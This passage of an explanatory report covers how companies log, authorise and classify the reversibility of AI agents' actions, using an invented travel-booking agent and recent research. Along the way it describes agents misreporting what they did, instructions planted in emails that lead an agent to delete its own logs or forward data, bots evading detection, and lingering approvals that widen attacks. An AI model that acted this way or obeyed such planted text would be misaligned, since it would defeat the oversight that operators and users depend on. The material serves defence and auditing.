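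The field names may still change. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development there, with no official release as of 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), an earlier version replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A query for the old name finds nothing in the new data, and people may not notice. Two agents in the same company can also use different field names, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older logging code to keep producing the old format unless the user opts into the new one.

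Someone also has to connect each agent framework to the standard. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing a team of AI agents that inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check its output, while engineers review the plan and the final change.

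In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to the monitoring tools they already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). This should save an operator work in recording Claude's part of a task. The operator still has to collect the record of an employee's approval in another app, and the state of the airline's reservation, from other sources.

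### The agent's account and the service's record

At the end of the Lisbon task, the agent tells the employee which flights it has booked. That message can omit a step, misstate a response or describe a change that never went through. The same model wrote the message and chose the actions, so a single misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent confused two Thursdays, it will book a flight for the wrong one and then report that she arrives in time for the meeting.

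A log written by the software around the agent is better evidence than the agent's own account, because the software copies every request and response, including any the agent leaves out. The log can still be wrong about what changed. If an airline changes an employee's flights but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the log will show a timeout. An agent that then tries again may pay for a second change.

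The airline's record is the best evidence of which flights the employee now has. But the airline doesn't have her message, the travel policy or any approval from her manager. If everyone at the company books through one shared login, the airline may not even know which employee asked for the change.

The operator therefore needs both records and a way to match them. Ideally, the software sends the log entry's identifier with each write and the service stores it. A write that appears in the log but not at the service probably failed. A change at the service with no log entry is more worrying, because something may have used the agent's credentials without being logged. If a service doesn't store an extra identifier or let customers search its records, the operator has to rely on reading the reservation back.

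### How a service can recognise an agent

The airline has its own reasons to know whether a person, a script or an AI agent is changing a reservation. It can rely on what the visitor declares, a cryptographic signature or the visitor's behaviour.

Browsers and bots declare a name in a header called the user agent, which anyone can fake. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity got around websites' restrictions by posing as ordinary visitors. Declared names can also be unreliable when no one is trying to deceive. In the paper's own tests, an agent built with the AutoGen framework usually named Microsoft's Edge browser in one header, while 93% of its requests named a windowless version of Chrome in another.

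Since June 2026, Microsoft Clarity has flagged bots that request pages a site's robots.txt file disallows. *Microsoft Clarity Now Flags Bots That Ignore Robots.txt* (Southern, 2026) describes filters by bot and by operator. Like any report that sorts bots by name, this breakdown is only as accurate as the identification behind it, and it omits bots that pass for people.

Signatures are much harder to fake than names, which anyone can copy. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare uses. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, registers the public one and keeps the private one secret. Its software signs each web request with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the registered public key. Producing a valid signature requires the private key.

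A valid signature shows who controls the key, but as Xu and Li point out, it doesn't show that an AI model is taking part, since an ordinary script can sign requests too. It also doesn't show which employee the agent is acting for or what she allowed, so in the action record the signature can support the agent field but not the principal or authority fields.

If visitors neither declare themselves nor sign, the service can only infer what they are from their behaviour. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to distinguish people from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. A simple neural network classed 39.1% of the sessions as human, a transformer model called SAINT 34.5%, and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth detector, XGBoost, identified every session as automated, but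 it relied on incidental features such as the absence of scroll events.

The detectors had no label for agents, so they classified every session as human or bot. When Choudhary and colleagues added a third label, three types of model found every agent in all 30 runs, even when the agent replayed recorded human mouse movements. The agent controlled the browser through Playwright, an automation tool that doesn't produce the raw stream of pointer and wheel events that a physical mouse does. Two measurements, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click duration, were enough to identify every agent.

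So the detector recognises browser automation, not AI, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. They expect it to miss agents that control the mouse through the operating system, as Anthropic's computer-use tool can. An ordinary Playwright script would presumably leave the same traces as the agent, but the study can't show whether the detector would distinguish the two, because its bot data was synthetic. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, although the result held when the researchers removed the features most closely tied to that task.

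Kang and colleagues tried to identify which agent was using a website. They sent six agents to a test site 30 times each and compared them with 30 people. Their classifier labelled every agent and human session correctly when it combined timing, network details and behaviour. Network details alone could not reliably separate Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which differed mainly in how they used the mouse and keyboard.

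A service would identify agents less accurately if it had to stop them before they acted. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was only a little above 60%. All the human participants used the same laptop, so the network features that distinguished people from agents may partly have identified that laptop. The behavioural features avoid this problem, but they depend on a site designed to bring out differences, and Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to decline as agents change.

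Xu and Li propose that a service ask visitors to prove that a model is involved. In their test, the service generates a passage of about 800 words from a secret template and asks a question about it. Eight models together answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), while two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. Answers used 1,647 tokens on average, and the models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The weakest model scored 85%, so a service that allowed only one attempt would turn it away about one time in seven.

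The challenge makes abuse more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A visitor can use a model to pass once and then run a script, so the service has to choose between frequent checks, which slow down honest agents, and rare ones, which let more scripted requests through. Xu and Li also tested whether visitors could be recognised by their behaviour, using 720 visits to a shopping site. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy and recognised every human visit in the test set, but two of them mistook nearly 50 of 360 bot visits for agents.

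These methods may help a shop sort its traffic, but none of them identifies the principal. For the Lisbon trip, the airline would learn more from a signed request with the company's task number than from any of the classifiers, and the company can send one without waiting for better detection.

### Privacy, retention and tampering

A record detailed enough to explain a mistake also shows where an employee travels, whom she emails and perhaps why she needs an accessible room. OpenTelemetry therefore advises against capturing prompts and model outputs by default. It says developers can record them in the spans for testing or where the storage meets privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and keeping only a reference in the span. An engineer investigating a slow tool call then doesn't need access to anyone's email.

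The company could also keep full details of writes but only the identifiers of what the agent read. Since 40,000 of its 50,000 monthly calls are reads, this would remove a lot of personal data and still show what changed. It would also make some investigations harder. If an instruction hidden in an email misled the agent, the email's identifier helps only while the email still exists.

Chan and colleagues discuss the concentration of power as well as privacy. If a few large providers held most agents' logs, they would know a great deal about the people and businesses those agents served. Keeping the record with the operator reduces this risk, though employees may still worry about their employer holding it.

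The company can base how long it keeps each type of record on how long mistakes take to surface. The employee will discover a wrong flight within days, but an auditor may not find a wrong expense claim until the end of the year, so the company might keep expense entries longer than hotel searches. Storage costs need not decide the matter, because 50,000 entries a month at five kilobytes each take up only 250 megabytes.

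Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act lists specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems, so a log could meet the requirement without every field in the entry for call 8. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, say otherwise.

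Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the original dates may change. The company's travel agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that chose which job applicants to interview probably would be.

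An agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. An agent with broad access to files could delete entries by mistake, or because an attacker planted an instruction to do so. The usual protection is to send entries to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes, using credentials the agent doesn't have.

The company can detect later changes to the log by chaining its entries. It uses a hash function *h*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and computes *F*(*n*) = *h*(entry *n*, *F*(*n* − 1)) for each entry. If someone alters entry 8, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any that follows. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly give a copy of the latest fingerprint to an outside party. Chaining can't reveal entries that were false from the start or actions the software never logged.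 To find those, the company has to compare its log with the services' own records.

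## Measuring whether an action was authorised

An action record shows what authority the agent relied on, but someone still has to judge whether that authority covered the action. Suppose the employee asks the agent to draft an email telling her client in Lisbon that she now arrives on Wednesday. The agent's credentials let it save drafts and send messages. If the agent sends the email, the mail server will accept it and the log will show no error, even though she asked only for a draft.

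Access permission is what the agent's credentials let it do, which here includes sending. The mandate covers only drafting. A specific approval is a person's agreement to one action, such as sending this text to this client.

| What the agent does | Access permission | Within the mandate | Specific approval | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a draft | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Shows her the draft, gets her yes and sends it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
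| Asks to send it, and she refuses | Yes | No | Refused | No, but nothing went out |
| Sends it without asking | Yes | No | None | No |

An operator who looks only at access can't tell these four cases apart. The company could take away the agent's ability to send email, but that would also block the messages people want sent. The approval in the second row covers only the text she saw. If the agent adds a sentence about her fee afterwards, it needs new approval.

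The same distinction applies to reads. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The rates in this section count only writes, but a mandate should also limit what the agent may look up.

### Writing the mandate as rules

"Rebook my trip" doesn't specify which flights an agent may change or how much it may spend. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose working out these limits before the agent acts. They call the result a delegation envelope, the set of actions the agent may take without asking. Organisations already delegate to people this way when they approve a spending rule once instead of approving every purchase.

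An action *a* has to meet four conditions to be inside the envelope:

- σ(*a*), the semantic condition: the action fits what the person asked for.
- ε(*a*), the evidentiary condition: it rests on permitted, up-to-date information.
- π(*a*), the procedural condition: it follows the permitted method.
- ι(*a*), the institutional condition: the agent has the authority to take it.

If *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent and ∧ means "and", the envelope is

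*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }.

An action that fails any one condition is outside, however well it does on the other three.

Armesto and Kolb's main example is a trip that an agent must rebook because a vendor has moved a meeting. The new flight has to arrive before the meeting starts. The agent must use the current travel policy and airline availability data less than 15 minutes old, and it must check the policy before it searches for alternatives. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. If the new flight costs $180 more, the agent may place a hold on the fare and draft a notification. If it costs $220 more, the agent has to ask. It may not buy the ticket without approval in either case.

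The invented company gives its agent more freedom. In call 8 of the Lisbon trip, for example, the agent changed the reservation outright. Either policy can work, as long as someone has written it down.

Written rules also make gaps easier to see. In Armesto and Kolb's example, one line lists when the agent may act alone, and another says it must escalate international trips, visa risks and fare rises above $200. A domestic change that costs $150 more and moves the traveller to business class is on neither list. Another line does require approval for a change of cabin, but a program that read only the two lists would have no instruction for this case. A company can guard against such gaps with a default rule that sends anything not expressly allowed to a person.

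Some conditions can't be checked with certainty. Software can compare a fare with a cap, but deciding whether a dinner was "with a client" may take a model's judgement. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. The agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least α(*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. A company might require 80% for a calendar note and 99% for a flight. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns 99% to judgements that are right only 90% of the time, the agent will make far more unauthorised bookings than the company intended.

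The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Armesto and Kolb predict, but have not tested, that the size and stability of an agent's envelope, and how well the agent keeps to it, will forecast its success at work better than the accuracy of its answers does. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as illustrations. They note that "authorised" means only that the policy in force allows an action, so a harmful policy can authorise harm.

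### Testing each write

With the mandate in this form, the company can measure how well the agent keeps to it:

1. Write each rule so that software can check it against the action record. "Changes above $200 need approval" is checkable, while "spend sensibly" is not.
2. Just before each write runs, have software outside the agent test it against the rules now in force.
3. Label the write as within the mandate, specifically approved, escalated and refused, or executed without authority.
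4. Count the labels at the end of the month.

If the rules can't decide a case, the software should pass it to a person and record that it did so.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which permits, defers or denies each action. The system first converts every request to a standard form, because agents can express the same action in many ways. For example, a rule about "production" servers has to apply to a request that calls them "prod", just as the travel company's fare rule has to work for prices in euros as well as dollars. If the system can't reach a decision, such as after a timeout, the action does not run.

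In Fatmi's test on one Apple computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.61. Even at 9.61 milliseconds each, checking the invented company's 10,000 monthly writes would take under two minutes, so most of the work is in writing good rules.

Faramesh also has a "shadow mode", in which the software evaluates and records each decision without enforcing it. This is a sensible way to begin, because the company can find and correct rules that are too strict before they disrupt an employee's travel. However, unauthorised writes still go through while shadow mode is on.

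The labels cover only the writes that reach the check. Fatmi measures this as coverage, the share of execution attempts that carry a valid decision. Coverage was 0.9993 in normal operation, and Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests deliberately added during the test. At that level, seven of the company's 10,000 writes would have no label, and the company could find them only in the services' own records.

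Shi and colleagues prove that no method can certify in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. Their proof uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes protected files only if that program eventually stops. Certifying this agent would require knowing whether the program stops, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine this. The result does not rule out useful evidence about a particular agent. It also doesn't affect a check on one proposed write, which only has to compare a fare with a cap.

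### What each rate hides

In the invented month, the agent attempts 10,000 writes. Of these, 150 are out-of-mandate actions, meaning that they lie outside the mandate and have no specific approval. People refuse 90 of the 150 after an escalation. The other 60 run because the company enforces its check on some tools and only observes the rest. If the remaining 9,850 writes all succeed, the agent executes 9,910 writes.

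| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-mandate share of attempted writes | 150 ÷ 10,000 | 1.5% | Whether anything stopped them |
| Share of out-of-mandate attempts that ran | 60 ÷ 150 | 40% | How many there were |
| Unauthorised share of executed writes | 60 ÷ 9,910 | 0.61% | The 90 attempts that people refused |
| Share of tasks with an unauthorised write | At most 60 ÷ 5,000 | At most 1.2% | Several bad writes in one task |

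Armesto and Kolb call the 40% figure the false-autonomy rate. It is the best of the four for judging the checks, but it can improve while the agent gets worse. If the agent made another 150 out-of-mandate attempts and people refused all of them, the rate would halve to 20%, though there would still be 60 unauthorised writes.

The 0.61% figure is the right one for judging how far to trust the changes the agent has made. Routine writes dilute it, however, just as extra reads dilute an error rate per tool call. Another 10,000 harmless calendar reminders a month would lower it to 0.30%.

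The share of tasks affected depends on how the errors cluster. If all 60 unauthorised writes come from one botched team rebooking, they affect one task in 5,000, or 0.02%. If they are spread across 60 tasks, they affect 1.2% and probably have a different cause. None of the four rates distinguishes a misplaced calendar entry from a non-refundable flight, so the company should also list each write individually, since 60 are few enough for one person to read.

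A careless approver would make some of these figures look better. A write that someone has specifically approved is authorised by definition, so if the approver had granted all 90 requests, the number of out-of-mandate attempts would have dropped from 150 to 60 with no change in the agent's behaviour. The quality of human approvals therefore needs to be measured separately.

It also matters whether the agent or a check stopped each of the 90. An agent that recognises the limit and asks is behaving better than one that submits the change and runs into a check, but both cases are labelled "escalated and refused". The record should distinguish them. An agent can also ask too often. One that escalated every write would make no unauthorised writes, but it would be useless. Armesto and Kolb therefore also measure over-escalation, the share of cases that the agent escalates even though they are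 inside the envelope.

Finally, the company can lower all four rates by widening the mandate. If it raises its fare cap from $200 to $400, some actions that counted as violations last month will now be permitted. To compare two months fairly, it has to apply the same rules to both.

### Can a log show why an action was permitted?

Fatmi argues that monitoring logs record what happened but can't be used to determine whether an action should have been allowed under another policy, because they don't capture the action in a standard form or the context of the decision beforehand.

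Call 8 of the Lisbon trip shows that Fatmi is right about basic logs. Such a log would show that the agent changed a reservation at 10:42 and that the airline confirmed it. Suppose that three weeks later the company bans one-stop flights for short trips, and an auditor looks at the booking in April. The auditor would see a one-stop flight and a policy that forbids it, and might wrongly label the change unauthorised.

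The complete entry for call 8 records more, but it still lacks the version of the travel policy and the result of the check. If it included both, the auditor could use the log alone to see which rule permitted the change on 6 March and to check the same write against the April policy.

Fatmi's own remedy, Faramesh, works in much the same way. It keeps an append-only record of each action, the policy version, the state of the system and the outcome. So the claim holds for logs of effects but not for logs of decisions. Fatmi develops Faramesh and has an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring is not enough, but part of the argument still holds. A log can't stop a write, so a company that wants to prevent unauthorised purchases needs a check that can block them.

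Faramesh's sample entry stores a fingerprint of the system's state, which can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't recreate a lost one. For the record to be useful later, the company therefore has to keep the values themselves, such as the fare and the seats available. It should also have the check, not the agent, fill in the reason for the decision.

### Steps that are allowed singly but not together

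Suppose the $200 cap applies to each change. The agent moves a flight to Wednesday, then to a later departure, then to a different airport, paying $150 each time. Each change passes the check, but together they add $450 to the trip.

Armesto and Kolb give an example from accounting. A user may have permission to draft a payment instruction and permission to approve a payment, while the organisation forbids the same person to do both in one workflow. They add a condition *G* for the whole sequence:

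*D*\* = { (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) : every *a*ⱼ is in its envelope, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) holds }.

*G* can limit total spending, restrict the order of steps and require different people to take different steps. For the company, it might limit the total added by all changes in one task to $200. The software then has to keep a running total under the task identifier and check each new write against the amount that remains.

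A total per task still misses an employee who makes three separate requests, and a total per employee misses ten employees who book the same overpriced hotel. Some dangerous combinations don't involve money. An agent may have good reasons to read salary data and to email a supplier, but it should not put the salary data in the email. Software can only check for a combination that someone has foreseen.

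*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved gaps: limits on combined actions, and enforcement while the agent is running. A company should therefore not assume that a low rate of unauthorised writes means a low rate of unauthorised sequences. It can at least run its sequence rules over each month's linked records and report how many tasks broke one, separately from the 60.

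### Authority passed to sub-agents

If the travel agent hands the hotel booking to a sub-agent, the employee's authority passes through several hands. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain from the human user to the operator, the main agent, the sub-agent and finally the tool. In a well-designed system, authority can only stay the same or narrow as it moves along the chain:

sub-agent's mandate ⊆ travel agent's mandate ⊆ what the employee may delegate under company policy.

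The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For the Lisbon trip, the travel agent might authorise the sub-agent to change one hotel booking, within the nightly cap, until the end of the day. If the travel agent passes on its own login instead, the sub-agent can also access the flights. A check against only the travel agent's mandate would then approve a flight cancellation by the sub-agent, even though its job was to find a room.

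An agent with more access than the person asking can also widen that person's authority by accident. For example, a junior employee might ask the travel agent for the finance director's itinerary. The agent uses one login for the whole company, so the airline would return the itinerary. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The check has to test the request against the employee's rights as well as the agent's.

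An email or web page an agent reads has no authority of its own, even if it contains an instruction. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where information came from. If an email tells the agent to forward the itinerary to an unfamiliar address, the record should show that the instruction came from the email and that no one with authority asked for the itinerary to be forwarded.

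The company should label a sub-agent's write by testing it against the narrowest mandate in the chain. If the handover did not record a mandate, the write belongs in a separate category, because nobody can say what the sub-agent was allowed to do. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

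### Approvals that outlast their purpose

People tire of approving the same action, so many agents offer to remember the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied how eight coding agents do this. They worked out the approval rules from the agents' implementations, then checked their reading by changing one feature of an action at a time and seeing whether the agent still allowed it. They found that an approval can outlast the task or session in which the user gave it.

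The agents also differ in how much a remembered approval covers. The last column below gives invented examples for a user who approves the command "git push origin draft", which uploads a draft version of some code.

| Agent | What the stored approval matches | What the approval might also allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same upload again |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | An upload to a different branch |
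| Gemini CLI | The program that the command runs | Other git commands |
| Goose | The name of the tool | Anything else that the tool can do |

The other four work differently. Cline and Continue keep permissions as settings, OpenHands remembers an approval within one conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

An action that exactly matches what was approved can still cause harm, because a command's effect depends on where and when it runs. "Publish the current folder" is harmless in a test project but may be disastrous in a folder of customer records. In tests with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 24.9 percentage points more often, on average, when earlier approvals were still in force. This shows that an old approval can remove a safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately collected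 the approvals each attack needed.

Remembered approvals are hard to avoid for scheduled agents, which run when no one is there to ask. But a broad, lasting approval is a change to the mandate, and the company should treat it as one, with an owner and an expiry date. The record of a specific approval should include the task, the exact content, the amount and the expiry time. The company can then count the writes that relied on an approval from an earlier task. If it labels them all as "specifically approved", its 0.61% figure will be too low.

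### When the service has not agreed

An employee can authorise an agent to use her airline account, but the airline may not want agents on its site. The lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity is about this difference between the user's permission and the site's. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon using a customer's account, which Amazon says its terms of service forbid.

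In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order never took effect because it was on hold during the appeal.

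On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The court held that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant is a tool, so Perplexity did not access the computers itself.

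How Comet connects to Amazon mattered in this case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that logs in from its operator's servers, as a company's travel-booking agent may well do.

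The ruling also doesn't give agents a general right to use any website. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves contract and tort claims open, and Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

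Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before, with a notice that unauthorised agents breach Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

The service's permission needs its own field, with values such as "allowed", "forbidden" and "not stated". Some companies will reasonably decide that respecting a service's terms is part of the mandate, but they should still report the two separately. Otherwise, if a large airline banned agents, every later write to its site would count as a violation, and readers couldn't pick out the 60 writes that the company's own rules forbade from the combined count.

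### Signed mandates for payments

Like the airline, a shop that receives an order from an agent can't see what the customer asked for. Payment protocols such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, address this by having the customer sign the mandate cryptographically. If the customer is present for the purchase, she can sign the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy later, she can sign limits, such as a hotel room in Lisbon on Wednesday for no more than €180.

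The shop or payment company checks the signature much as a service checks a signed web request. The check fails if the agent or anyone else changes the amount from €180 to €280. The company can store the signed mandate in the authority field of its action record. The mandate is much stronger evidence than a note that the agent "relied on the employee's message".

A signature proves that someone with the customer's key agreed to a particular text, but not that the customer read it. It also doesn't cover requirements the text leaves out. For example, a noisy room across the river from the meeting would satisfy the €180 mandate. Actions that are permitted but don't serve the customer's purpose need a different measurement. If the mandate doesn't limit the agent to one purchase, someone also has to count the purchases, or the agent could book three rooms with three valid signatures.

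### Testing compliance before deployment

Benchmarks can show how well an agent follows rules before it handles real bookings. Many score only whether the agent finished the task. ST-WebAgentBench, a test for agents that use websites, also reports "completion under policy", which counts a task only if the agent finished it and followed every applicable rule.

The two scores can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent finishes 80 of 100 test tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 80, while another finishes 65 and breaks a rule in three of those. The first has the higher completion rate, but the second is slightly ahead on completion under policy, 62% against 60%. Completion under policy still leaves out violations in unfinished tasks. An agent that cancels the wrong flight and then gives up scores zero for that task, the same as one that gives up without doing anything.

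Armesto and Kolb propose a test that would help explain the violations. Each altered version of a task changes one of the four conditions and leaves everything else looking normal. In a rebooking task, the tester might swap the travel policy for an outdated one, withdraw the usual booking tool, or give the agent a role that may search for flights but not change them. An agent given the outdated policy should reject it and fetch the current one.

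They would then compare an agent given more computing time with one given explicit written rules. If the rules help and the extra time doesn't, the problem was the mandate rather than the agent's ability. They have not run this experiment, but a company could try a small version with twenty of its own past trips. That would also test the company's own rules, which a public benchmark can't do. An agent with a perfect benchmark score may still book business class for an extra $150 if the company's travel policy doesn't say who has to approve the upgrade.

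## Measuring whether an action can be undone

If the agent moves the employee's flight to the wrong Wednesday, the airline may put her back on the old flight for free, charge her a fee to do so, or be unable to because it has already sold the seat. Whether the company's rules allowed the change doesn't determine whether it can be reversed, so each write needs a second label. This label, its reversibility class, records whether someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change, or do neither.

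### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone saved the complete earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made just before the action.
- The principal can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an action fails one of these tests, it may still be possible to compensate for it with a known further action that leads to a state the principal accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost she can know in advance. An action is irreversible if nothing can undo its effect or make up for it.

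Suppose the agent deletes a file from a shared drive that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The employee can restore the file herself and no outsider is involved, so the deletion is restorable. On day 31 the deletion becomes permanent even if nobody does anything further, so the company should record the deadline along with the class.

A refund compensates for a purchase rather than undoing it. If the agent buys a €400 ticket by mistake and the airline returns €360, the employee has lost €40 and her card statement shows two transactions. A sent email fails the test about outsiders because the client has already read it, even if the agent deletes its own copy.

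An undo that drops a database table is harder to judge. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a tool creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and the undo drops the table. The database then matches its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would count the undo as a success, even though the colleague's row is gone. A proper check has to confirm both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work has survived.

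### Earlier versions of the idea

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the strict definition that researchers in automated planning have long used, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. In 1987, database researchers introduced the "saga", a long transaction in which each step has a compensating step.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It measures how far the agent has cut itself off from states that it could otherwise have reached:

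penalty = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(0, *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*a*, *s*)), summed over all states *s* in *S*.

Here *a* is the current state, *b* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If four states are all fully reachable from *b* and the agent's action puts one of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 1/4. Because *b* includes whatever other people would have done anyway, the agent can't lower its penalty by wiping out a colleague's edits to restore the starting state.

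An airline's reservation system has too many states to list, so an operator needs a cruder measure, such as a label for whether each kind of action can be undone.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the last column come from the invented company.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy | Example |
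|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing external within a declared boundary | Act alone | Look up a flight |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft with saved versions |
| R2, compensable | Can't be restored exactly, but someone can compensate for it at a limited cost known in advance | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget | Change a flight |
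| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time | Change who can open a folder |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone | Email a client |

If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover a tool that malfunctions.

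Call 8 of the Lisbon trip, the flight change, is R2 rather than R1. The company has saved the old itinerary but can't restore it if the airline has sold the seat or raised the fare.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be undone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, and POLAR also counts outbound messages as irreversible. A correction is probably enough if the email gave the wrong arrival day, but useless if it contained salary data. For monitoring, the stricter label is safer, because software can detect that a message left the company more easily than it can determine whether a correction would repair the damage. The company should publish whichever rule it chooses alongside the figures, since reclassifying email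 could greatly change the share of actions counted as irreversible.

Automatic notifications cause a similar problem, since moving a meeting may also email everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a call by the change to the meeting and ignore the incidental message, but they admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

### What a tool's own hints leave out

The quickest way to assign a class is to use what the tool's maker has declared. Besides the read-only mark, the Model Context Protocol has hints for whether a tool is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None of these hints covers whether an action can be undone. The destructive hint separates changes that delete or overwrite something from those that only add to it, so sending an email counts as non-destructive because it only adds a message to someone's inbox. Model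 Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to these hints in the protocol's July 2026 revision.

Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to translate the hints into classes. Read-only tools are R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems are R4. Of the rest, destructive tools are R3 and non-destructive tools are R1. No combination of hints produces R2, so the rule can't represent a refund.

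They then compared the results with their own registry, which lists 536 tools from 20 servers and gives a class and a reason for each. They found comparable hints for 481 tools, and the two labels differed for 118 of them, or 24.5%. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If the software asked a person before any call of class R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether it asked for 61 tools. It would ask unnecessarily for 41 of them and fail to ask for 20, including ten that their makers had marked read-only and the registry labels R4. These counts treat the registry as correct, although it is still a draft.

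### How reliable is a declared registry?

A registry can take a call's arguments into account, because the same database tool may be R0 for a simple query and R4 for a deletion. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and assign a lower class only to narrowly defined safe forms of a call. For instance, they don't treat a query as harmless just because it begins with "SELECT", since it may call a function that changes data.

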